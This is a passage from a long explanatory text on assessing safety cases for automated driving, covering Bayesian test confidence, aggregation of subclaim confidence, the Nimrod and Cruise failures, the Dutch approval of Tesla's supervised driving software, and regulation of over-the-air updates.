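Suppose the detector passes the first suite, and the team writes a second with different streets, people and weather. If the two suites were independent and equally good, passing both would raise confidence from 50% to 98.9%, because the ratios multiply (9.5 × 9.5 ≈ 90).

But both suites run on the same simulator. A bad detector that passed the first suite may have passed because the simulator leaves out glare, and the second suite leaves it out too. Suppose such a detector passes the second suite 80% of the time, while a good detector that passed the first passes the second 99% of the time. The second pass then has a ratio of only about 1.24:

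| Evidence | Probability that the detector meets its requirement |
|---|---:|
| None | 50% |
| First suite passed | 90.5% |
| Second suite passed, same simulator | 92.2% |
| Second suite passed, fully independent | 98.9% |

The team would usually learn more from fewer track tests with a real camera. These aren't fully independent either if the same people chose the scenarios and overlooked the same kind of clothing.

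Dependence between test runs in the same suite also matters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) treats as unknown both the probability that a run fails and the probability that a run fails when the previous one failed. For a camera-based brake, the second probability can be much higher than the first, as SMIRK's repeated misses of the same person showed.

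### How prior knowledge changes the test distance

The earlier formula for a test without events required 300,000 km to show with 95% confidence that the brake stops the car needlessly at most once per 100,000 km. The 95% means that a brake exactly at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what engineers had reason to believe before the test.

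Bayesian inference takes that prior knowledge into account, but it normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers can rarely justify so much detail, and a distribution chosen for convenience may be more optimistic than they intended. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this danger. Engineers state only the prior beliefs they can defend, and the method uses the least favourable prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

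For the emergency brake, suppose engineers are 90% confident from the design and earlier tests that the rate is at most one needless stop per million kilometres, a tenth of the limit. If the road test then produces no needless stop, the least favourable possibility is that the remaining 10% lies just above the limit, where a bad brake is most likely to get through the test unnoticed. The 90% lies at exactly one stop per million kilometres, the worst rate that the engineers' statement allows. This gives

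confidence ≥ θe^(−εn) ÷ [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)],

where θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate it refers to, p the limit and n the distance driven. The results depend heavily on θ:

| Prior confidence in at most one stop per million km | Distance without a stop for 95% confidence in the limit | Confidence in the limit after 300,000 km without a stop |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 571,000 km | 62% |
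| 50% | 327,000 km | 94% |
| 90% | 83,000 km | 99% |

The same clean record of 300,000 km can justify 62% or 99% confidence, depending on the strength of the prior evidence. A team with strong prior evidence needs to drive less than a third of the distance required by the original formula, while a team with little prior evidence needs to drive more than that formula required.

The formula can also be applied to RAND's estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. A developer that starts with 90% confidence that its cars have at most a hundredth of the human death rate would need about 69 million miles without a death, which would take RAND's fleet of a hundred cars roughly three years instead of 12.5. With only 10% prior confidence, it would need about 476 million. Zhao and colleagues likewise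 conclude that prior knowledge can help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing.

This condition is hard to meet for a learned detector, because engineers can't review its parameters as they can a brake controller's code. Most of their confidence in it therefore comes from tests, and they can't count the same test twice, once to set the prior and again as new evidence.

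A single needless stop during the road test would make confidence in the claim collapse. The least favourable prior would now put the engineers' 90% on a rate close to zero, which the stop makes very unlikely. To avoid this, the engineers must also justify a lower bound on the rate, in effect admitting before the test that the brake is not perfect.

The calculation also assumes one unchanging product. In earlier work, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, examined 51 months of Waymo's public road tests, during which the company kept updating its software. For that data they used separate models that track changes in how often human drivers took over.

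### The trouble with 150 subclaims

The methods so far concern a single claim. The scheme from Warwick and Wayve has at least 150 subcases, and Chen and colleagues list the measurement of confidence among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Suppose assessors are 99% confident in each of 150 subclaims. If the subclaims are independent, the probability that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁵⁰ = 22%.

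If the subclaims may depend on one another in unknown ways, the only safe method is to add up the doubt in each. With 150 subclaims and 1% doubt in each, the total is 150%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence in the overall claim is zero. To guarantee 95% overall, assessors would need about 99.97% confidence in every subclaim, and nobody can judge evidence such as a test manager's CV that precisely.

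These results measure confidence that all 150 subclaims are true. They do not mean that the vehicle is probably unsafe, because a car can be safe even if one of its testers lacks a required certificate. Bloomfield and Rushby proposed both calculations in earlier work but no longer recommend them for general use, because the results are always very low for a large case and hardly depend on the argument's content.

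Their new method asks how the subclaims work together. The table applies their formulas to three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---:|
| All must be true; dependence unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All must be true; independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply 90% by the later confidences given the earlier ones (89% and 95%) | 76.1% |
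| Each covers an equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| They cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the risk | Weighted average | 86.5% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each removes doubts about the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three starting numbers can give an answer anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so an assessor who reports "86% confidence" without explaining how the subclaims relate has told the manager very little. For the 150 subclaims at 99%, the averaging formula gives 99% instead of 22%, but it is valid only if each subclaim covers its own share of the risk. Claims about test planning and test execution don't meet this condition, because a bad plan can spoil the value of well-run tests.

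Some arguments do require multiplying the confidence in each step. For taking a dangerous AI system out of service, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* estimated 48% confidence in detecting a new kind of attack, 81% in revising the safety case, and 56% in switching the system off. Each step is useless unless the one before it succeeds, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product, 22%, exactly right here.

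The last formula in the table is the most tempting, because a team can raise its confidence figure by adding evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which testing justifies 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis justifies 90%. Multiplying the doubts, 5% and 10%, leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. They then multiply this by their 90% confidence in the side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent, which brings the result to just under 90%.

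This is less than the 95% that testing alone justified, so the extra evidence seems to have reduced confidence. The drop occurs because the calculation assigns no confidence to the case where the side claim is false. The test results would still stand in that case, and taking the highest value, as in the row above, would give 95%. An assessor who is unsure about independence should calculate both figures.

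### Counterexamples, and a reply

In the NASA study *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 older techniques. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then varied it to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples for nine of the techniques. The other three had no example suitable for varying.

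One technique for scoring how well evidence supports a safety claim can hide bad evidence among good evidence. In an argument about 21 hazards, the safety claim scored 0.80 out of 1. When Graydon and Holloway supposed that the evidence for one hazard was very poor, the score fell only to 0.77. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or how engineers controlled the risks, and the score dropped to 0.08. A manufacturer could raise or lower such a score almost at will by splitting or merging entries in its hazard list.

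Another technique's result barely depended on confidence that the hazard list was complete. Lowering that confidence from 85% to 0.1% reduced the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from 89.5% to 86.4%. A third technique used a questionnaire to score the reliability of a hazard log. One item was whether information on the staff's competence existed. Two incompetent engineers could earn a very high score because the company had plenty of information documenting their incompetence.

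Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. One was backed by an experiment with 31 master's students, and another by a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Most of the others had only an example that produced a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should yet rely on such a technique to decide whether a critical system may enter service.

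Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method calculates confidence only after assessors have dealt with the defeaters and judged the argument logically sound. A subclaim with very poor evidence would fail that check, so averaging could never hide it. They also multiply confidence in the listed hazards by confidence in the side claim that the list is complete. If the first is 90%, as in the original example, and the second is 85%, the result is 76.5%. If the second were 0.1%, the result would be 0.09%.

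Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing about splitting claims. If one subclaim has 95% confidence and another 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first with ten subclaims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call this example contrived, because arguments divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each deserve less confidence. But a car's safety case can be divided naturally in several ways, as the schemes from Warwick, MISRA and Aurora show, and a team under pressure to release has a reason to prefer the one with the best score.

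The logical check also catches only subclaims that assessors reject. If they accept a subclaim about needless braking with 70% confidence and the other 149 subclaims with 99%, the average falls only from 99% to 98.8%. A list of subclaims sorted by confidence is more useful than the average because it makes the weak one obvious. Bloomfield and Rushby still suggest using the older, stricter calculations as an additional warning of weak subclaims.

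Numbers can also help a manager decide whether more evidence is worth its cost. Bloomfield and Rushby use the formula

risk = confidence × risk if the argument is right + (1 − confidence) × risk if it is wrong.

Suppose the limit is one needless stop per 100,000 km, and the brake stops the car needlessly at exactly that rate if the safety argument is right but ten times as often if it is wrong. At 90% confidence in the argument, the expected rate is 1.9 needless stops per 100,000 km, nearly twice the limit. At 99% confidence, it is 1.09. The calculation shows why confidence matters more when being wrong would be worse, even if the figures can't be justified to two decimal places.

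Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that few practitioners in published surveys are enthusiastic about numerical confidence figures. Their report supports its new formulas with derivations and invented examples, which show that the mathematics is consistent. Graydon and Holloway had proposed stricter tests: whether different assessors reach similar results, whether harmless differences between arguments leave the result roughly the same, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until a method passes these tests, its confidence figures are better suited to comparing parts of a safety case than to deciding whether to approve a release.

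### Scoring a case from the bottom up

Developers of automated driving systems need a way to review thousands of documents without estimating a probability for each. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo approach that starts with individual claims and their evidence. Assessors score each claim on procedural support, which is whether the company has formally specified the process behind the claim, and on implementation support, which is whether it can demonstrate that people apply that process. They score the status of each piece of evidence separately.

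Applied to the emergency brake, an assessment of the claim "analysts investigate every report of needless braking within five days" could look like this:

| What the assessor checks | Finding | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural support | An approved procedure names the analysts, the deadline and the data they need | Strong |
| Implementation support | Records show that analysts met the deadline for 31 of 40 reports | Weak |
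| Evidence status | The procedure is current, but the records stop two months ago | Needs an update |

The separate scores for this claim show that the company should hire analysts or extend the deadline, and that rewriting the procedure would achieve nothing. A single score might show only that the claim is "fairly well supported". Schnelle and colleagues intend the results mainly to help the company decide what to improve, and separate scores suit that purpose. They also discuss who should govern the assessments and when to carry them out.

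Both domains concern processes, so the case still needs product evidence, such as the measured rate of needless braking. A fully supported claim can also be irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support, and an assessor working upwards from the evidence may not notice. Schnelle and colleagues call their approach "not conclusive on its own" and present it as a first step towards assessing the credibility of a whole case.

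Other developers have begun to standardise such reviews. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Assessment of Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicles* (2025) sets out principles and criteria for repeatable assessments, with examples of how to find gaps and evaluate uncertainty. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) proposes three stages. Assessors first trace the argument to cases that others have already reviewed, such as the Open Autonomy Safety Case, and evaluate the quality of the evidence in a later stage. Comparing a safety case with a template is a quick way to find missing claims, but it will not reveal what the template omits, such as cybersecurity in the Open Autonomy template.

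### Language models as drafters and reviewers

A large safety case takes so long to read that researchers have tried using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to help. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* uses them to draft a case from a template. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) uses them to review one. The researchers give the model an assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation, a single review criterion with a description, and step-by-step instructions for applying it. The model scores the case on that criterion. One of the cases concerns Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform.

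Engineers can judge such a reviewer in the same way as a test suite, by planting flaws and counting how many it finds. Suppose a case has 150 steps, ten of them flawed, and the model flags 80% of the flawed steps and 20% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flawed steps | 8 | 2 |
| Sound steps | 28 | 112 |

People would have to examine 36 steps instead of 150 and would find eight of the ten flaws. More than three-quarters of the flags would be false alarms. A step without a flag would still have a 1.8% chance of being flawed, down from 6.7% before the review. The model therefore saves time, but the absence of a flag is modest evidence that a step is sound, because a sound step is only four times as likely as a flawed one to go unflagged.

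These error rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the kind of flaw. A model can identify a claim that has no evidence from the text alone, but not that the tested detector was an older version if every document labels it "release 1.0". A manufacturer should therefore measure the rates separately for missing evidence, faulty reasoning and false statements, using flaws like those its own engineers have made.

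If the same model drafts the argument and then searches it for defeaters, the draft and the review are no more independent than two test suites run on one simulator. A model that omitted factory misalignment of the camera from its list of hazards may well miss it again when reviewing the list.

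## Who checks the case, and what have past cases missed?

Engineers who helped design the emergency brake are poorly placed to notice what they overlooked, so ISO 26262 requires independent review, with more independence at higher ASILs. For an ASIL D requirement, the functional safety assessor must come from another department of the manufacturer or from another company, and must not depend on the development team for management, resources or the decision to release.

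Reviewers also differ in what they can see:

| Reviewer | Usual access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the team | Raw test data, code, the engineers themselves | Shares the company's assumptions and its interest in a release |
| Independent assessor | The safety case and the documents that the manufacturer supplies | The manufacturer usually pays and agrees the scope |
| Approval authority | The documents that the regulation requires, and its own tests | Has less time and fewer specialists than the manufacturer |
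| The public | Summaries, crash data, recall notices | Cannot check a claim against its evidence |

An assessor who reads only documents would miss the camera timestamp that has two meanings, and a colleague has no particular reason to doubt a definition that everyone in the company accepts. The manufacturer therefore needs an outside assessor who is allowed to request new tests, as authorities will be able to do for automated driving systems under UN Regulation No. 185.

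### What Aurora and Waymo have published

Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a human driver in spring 2025. It announced beforehand that it had closed its safety case, meaning that its own reviewers accepted the evidence for every claim about that route and those conditions. Its *Driverless Safety Report* (2025) describes its methods, but the company kept the evidence, the pass marks and the list of remaining risks private.

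Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat. Its chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the truck maker PACCAR had asked for this because the truck contained prototype parts, and that Aurora did not consider the person necessary for safety. Outsiders can't tell who was right, because they can't see what Aurora argued about those parts in its closed safety case.

Waymo has published more about how it decides whether to release software. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes separate checks of the hardware, the driving behaviour and the daily operation of the fleet. Managers weigh the results together before a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò and colleagues, 2025) adds criteria for approving new software. Both papers describe what Waymo assesses, but neither gives the numerical thresholds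 that would stop a release.

Waymo has also hired outside auditors for parts of its operation, including the staff who advise its cars remotely. Each audit covers a single programme, not the top claim of the safety case. Waymo's crash data is more useful to outsiders because they can use it to repeat the comparison with human drivers. But a fleet with a good overall crash record can still have a specific fault, such as the one that led to Waymo's recall over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses.

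### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft from Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The aircraft had a recent safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote it between 2001 and 2005 for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

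Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that belief. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

One of the false entries was easy to check. The safety case rated a fuel leak in the relevant part of the aircraft as "improbable", meaning it might happen to one aircraft in the life of the fleet. The air force's board of inquiry found from maintenance records that the fleet averaged 40 fuel leaks a year. Three organisations had failed to compare the rating with these existing records.

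Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the aircraft write them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start from what could go wrong. A carmaker could repeat the Nimrod mistake by treating years without complaints about an old emergency brake as proof that the hazards of a new one are under control.

### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before stopping again.

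Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm published its report in January 2024, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to clear the lane after such an impact. A camera still showed the woman's legs, but the software did not recognise that a person was under the car.

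Clearing the lane after a minor crash is a sensible requirement, since a stationary car can cause another collision. It rests on the assumption that nobody is under or against the car. Cruise never published its full safety case, so outsiders can't say whether this assumption was missing from it or was there with poor evidence. The events do show which claims were false:

| Claim that the car needed | What happened |
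|---|---|
| After a collision, the car knows what it hit and where | It took a frontal collision with a pedestrian for a side impact |
| It moves again only if this can't injure anyone | It moved with a person underneath |
| It keeps account of a pedestrian who disappears from view | It lost track of her |

Philip Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes another failure, this one before the impact. The woman was still in the road as traffic moved towards her. Koopman argues that a careful driver would have responded to the danger she was in while she was still in the next lane, whereas the robotaxi kept going until its own lane was blocked. A safety case limited to obstacles in the car's path would not have covered this.

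Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after such a crash. Regulators had also lost confidence in the company. According to Quinn Emanuel, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials the day after the crash. Staff played or tried to play the full video for the officials but did not mention the dragging. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing the video properly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. A regulator that relies on a manufacturer for evidence needs a way to find anything the manufacturer has left out, such as direct access to the recordings.

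### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the method. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that asking people to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and explain away the rest. She wants engineers to put their effort into hazard analysis instead, looking for ways the system could hurt someone. She also found very little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, as most publications in their favour offered opinions or examples.

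Defenders have answered the first point by changing what goes into the case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein propose in *Eliminative Induction* (2013) that confidence should grow only as engineers find reasons for doubt and remove them. The defeaters in Assurance 2.0 serve the same purpose. This helps, but a team that wants to sell its product can still list only the defeaters it knows how to refute. The manufacturer of the emergency brake would do better to assign the search for defeaters to people whose success depends on finding a flaw.

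Another reply is that bad safety cases reflect bad practice, not a flaw in the method. Tim Kelly, who developed much of Goal Structuring Notation, had already criticised several kinds in *Are "Safety Cases" Working?* (2008), including cases that justify a finished design after the fact and cases that nobody reads after approval. The alternatives have the same weakness, since a company can also follow a fixed list of rules without thinking about safety. But if organisations under commercial pressure usually write poor safety cases, the merits of an ideal one do little to protect road users.

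Leveson's criticism that there is a lack of evidence that safety cases work still largely stands. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined real safety arguments and found faulty reasoning that review had not removed. In a 2017 study for NASA, David Rinehart, Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill examined what it would mean for assurance cases to "work", and had to rely mainly on practitioners' experience for support. Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret. For example, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms, but it reformed the regulator and the safety rules at the same time.

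A regulator should therefore not accept the existence of a safety case as evidence of safety. But none of this shows that safety cases don't work. A decisive study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare and researchers can't easily assign some companies to write a case and others not to.

### What the Dutch authority approved

A European dispute over Tesla's driving software shows how review works when only one authority has examined the evidence in depth. The software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human supervises, so it is driver assistance, not an ADS. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on April 10, 2026, initially only for the Netherlands. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be ready to take over immediately, and sensors monitor their eyes and whether their hands are available.

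The system does not fully comply with UN Regulation No. 171, so the approval relies on Article 39 of the EU's approval law. This article lets an authority make exceptions for new technology that is at least as safe as the rules require. In its published evidence, Tesla's *Article 39*, the company asked for five exemptions. The system would be allowed to:

- start manoeuvres by itself on motorways without asking for hands on the wheel, as long as it can monitor the driver visually;
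- do the same on other roads;
- start a manoeuvre even if it has detected that the driver is inattentive;
- corner harder than the regulation permits;
- exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to suit the surrounding traffic.

RDW reviewed Tesla's FSD Supervised far more deeply than QinetiQ reviewed the Nimrod, examining the system for more than 18 months. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes over 3,000 hours of its own testing, with more than 1,000 test runs, on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with the system in Europe. It compared data from test cars with data from recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its own specialists checked Tesla's statistics.

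RDW has described its conclusion in different ways. In April it called the system "safer than other driver assistance systems", but in its later explanation it said "at least as safe", a weaker claim. RDW also maintains that correct use contributes positively to road safety. That claim needs a different comparison, with a driver who has only the emergency brake and other safety functions that EU law already requires.

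### What the numbers support

Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system than in its manually driven cars with active safety features. These figures come from North America, and RDW says the American and European versions are not comparable. Tesla also acknowledges its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If drivers mostly switch the system on when driving is easy, it will look safer than it is.

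In Europe, Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles without a collision that the company attributed to the system. By the formula from the section on testing, this gives 95% confidence that the rate of such collisions is below about one per 265,000 miles. The result also reflects the system and its drivers together, and engineers testing a car are likely to pay more attention than customers who have used it for months.

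The evidence for the third exemption, on inattentive drivers, does not show how reliably the car detects inattention. The car had issued a driver-monitoring warning in the seven seconds before only 2.5% of 513 million North American lane changes. Tesla takes this as a sign that drivers were attentive, but a monitor that misses inattention also produces few warnings. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that American owners have defeated the monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads and photographs of themselves. The safety case therefore needs a separate test of how often the European monitor misses a distracted driver.

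Tesla had also shown regulators much weaker statistics. In *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators*, Kirkham and Mannes found that it had sent Dutch regulators a link to its safety report and shown Swedish regulators a claim that cars using the system travel over seven times as far between crashes as average American drivers. Tesla had counted only its crashes severe enough to trigger an airbag, while the national figure included much milder ones. It had also compared its fairly new cars with an older national fleet. RDW replied that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics. In *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, Sterling reported that the minister also denied that the approval rested on them.

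When RDW gave its explanation, it counted nearly 40,000 Dutch cars with the system and about 24 million kilometres without any "relevant incidents", a term the explanation does not define. This is good evidence that such incidents are not frequent, provided RDW would have learned of every one. Deaths are far too rare for that distance to reveal more than a little about their rate.

### The objections and the vote

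The Swedish Transport Administration objected to a Tesla function that, as designed, let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by a chosen margin. In a letter of April 30, described in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), the administration recommended voting against EU approval unless Tesla removed the ability to speed. Officials in Denmark and Estonia answered that the driver remains responsible. Holding the driver responsible settles who pays the fine but does not make the higher speed any safer for pedestrians.

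Sweden wanted a car that obeys the speed limit, so Tesla's evidence could not have satisfied it. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the detected limit, and found that in 98% of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median of the surrounding traffic. This supports the claim that the car speeds no more than others do.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, objected mainly to the secrecy. Six days after the approval, ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW to publish its evidence of a safety benefit and of how well the driver monitoring works. It also asked about night driving, overreliance after months of use, and American investigations into cars running red lights and into cameras impaired by glare. RDW says it can't always give details because manufacturers share commercially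 sensitive information with it. According to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since Tesla requested confidentiality in 2024.

That matters more because other countries relied on the Dutch work. By September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the approval without tests of their own, Popa reports. ETSC warned in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026) that there is no independent body to investigate these systems across Europe once they are in use. RDW has increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. According to ETSC, when a Swiss official asked in July whether RDW would also analyse the data for countries that adopt the approval, RDW answered that it would contact the national authorities if situations arose there.

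Pressure from other governments changed the product. In November, RDW approved a cut in the maximum margin for exceeding the speed limit from 50% to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the margin now resets to zero at every start, drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and attention warnings come earlier. Tesla also changed the name Full Self-Driving, which could mislead customers about what the car can do, to Tesla Assisted Driving.

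EU governments may vote on December 15, 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, which had been among the strongest critics, announced on December 4 that it would vote in favour and asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). Six months after a rejection, the Dutch approval would end, along with those of the other countries that recognised it (twelve in all, by Jakobi's count).

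Jakobi adds that the European Commission still considers further technical changes necessary before an EU-wide release. The software that governments vote on will therefore differ from the version RDW approved in April, and someone will have to show which of the original test results still apply.

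## What happens to the case when the software is updated?

The emergency brake's manufacturer faces the same problem with its first update. Customers have complained that release 1.0 sometimes brakes for reflections on wet roads, which the detector mistakes for people, though only for a fraction of a second. Release 1.0 brakes once the detector has reported a person in two consecutive images, and release 1.1 will wait for a third. The detector stays the same because retraining it would raise further problems, which the next section covers.

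At 30 images a second, waiting for a third image delays the brakes by 33 ms. A car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm in that time. The update should reduce needless braking, but the car might now hit someone when release 1.0 would have stopped just in time.

### Tracing the change through the case

Before testing release 1.1, engineers carry out a change impact analysis, in which they trace the requirements, claims and evidence that the change may have invalidated. For this update, the result could look like this:

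| Part of the case | Effect of waiting for a third image | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | The car may ignore someone who is visible in only two images before stepping behind a van | Adds the hazard and a test for it |
| Share of images in which the detector misses a person | None, because the network is identical | Keeps the test report and compares checksums of the two network files |
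| Delay from other software | Probably none | Repeats one short measurement |
| Stopping for pedestrians | The brakes act later | Repeats track tests |
| Needless braking | It can only become rarer | Keeps the road tests and adds an argument for doing so |

Engineers have to trace the change up to the claims about the whole car. The 100 ms deadline for the braking command is measured from the last image that the brake needs, so release 1.1 still meets it. Someone who checked only that claim would miss that the car now stops 46 cm further on.

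A regression test repeats an earlier test to check whether a change has broken something that worked. Repeating every test would be safest, but track time is expensive. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), a paper on machines under software control, proposes CRISP, a method that orders the tests by the margin with which the old version met each requirement. Suppose the car running release 1.0 stopped 30 cm short of the dummy in one run at 50 km/h and 4 metres short in another. The extra 46 cm would probably turn the first run into a collision, so engineers should repeat that one first.

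Old margins are a good guide when an update shifts the car's behaviour slightly, as here, but a poor one when it introduces a new fault. If a programming error made release 1.1 miscount the images whenever the wipers started, the car could hit a dummy that it used to avoid by 4 metres. The team should therefore also repeat a random selection of the tests that the car passed by a wide margin.

Suppose the car does touch the dummy in the first run. The team changes release 1.1 so that the car waits for a third image only if it could still stop afterwards. This solves the problem on a dry track, but the brake now relies on an estimate of stopping distance, which is least certain on wet roads, where the reflections occur. The engineers have to repeat the impact analysis, add an assumption about grip to the case, and test it on a wet track before the top claim can refer to release 1.1.

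### Who must agree to the update

In countries that apply it, UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. An authority audits these procedures, and the certificate lasts at most three years. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new complete vehicles since July 7, 2026 if their manufacturer sends updates after registration that affect approved characteristics, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

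For each update, the manufacturer has to determine which other systems depend on the changed one, whether the update affects an approved system, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. Release 1.1 changes when the car brakes, so the approval tests under Regulation No. 152 may no longer cover the brake. The manufacturer then has to notify the authority, which can accept that the car still complies or require a further test report. An update that only changes the colours of the navigation map would not need this notification.

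Regulation No. 156 also introduced software identification numbers, one for each UN regulation that the software helps the vehicle to meet. An inspector can read them through the car's diagnostic socket. A number has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval, so cars with releases 1.0 and 1.1 could have the same number. A safety case should therefore refer to exact software versions and their checksums. The manufacturer must keep a register of these for each number.

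The World Forum adopted amendments in November 2025. Under the interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' 2026 working paper *UN R156*, a manufacturer that updates registered cars must assign a number for every approval it assesses during the update, unless it plans no updates for that system. Another proposal would add such numbers to the emergency braking regulation and several others. It would also allow separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026). Governments were still discussing the proposal in September 2026.

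None of this amounts to a review of the safety case. The manufacturer has to show that its testing procedures are appropriate and confirm that each update has passed them, but it does not have to argue that the tests were sufficient for that particular update. Responsibility can also be split between authorities. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in which one authority certified a manufacturer's procedures and another approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement harder.

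ISO 24089, a voluntary standard from 2023, covers the engineering work in more detail. Its scope runs from the servers that send out an update to the "campaign", in which the manufacturer selects the target vehicles, delivers the software and tracks the results. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026) notes that the guidance on Regulation No. 156 refers to the standard but is not mandatory.

China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on software upgrades in February 2025. Manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before sending them out, though a filing is not the same as a technical review. An update that changes the vehicle's approved technical parameters also needs approval. If an update removes a safety defect, the manufacturer must treat it as a recall and file a plan with the market regulator.

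In the United States, no authority approves an update in advance. But a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days and carry out a recall, even if most cars have already installed an update that fixes it. In 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla why it had not filed a recall for an update that improved Autopilot's detection of emergency vehicles.

The manufacturer of the emergency brake therefore has to decide whether release 1.1 is an improvement or a recall remedy. That decision is hard to avoid if customers' reports show that release 1.0 brakes needlessly more than once per 100,000 km, because the car then exceeds the limit for acceptable safety that the manufacturer set in its own safety case.

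Counting installations also doesn't show whether a remedy works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention and sent the fix over the air. NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix four months later, partly because of crashes in cars that had received it. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

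### The first thousand cars

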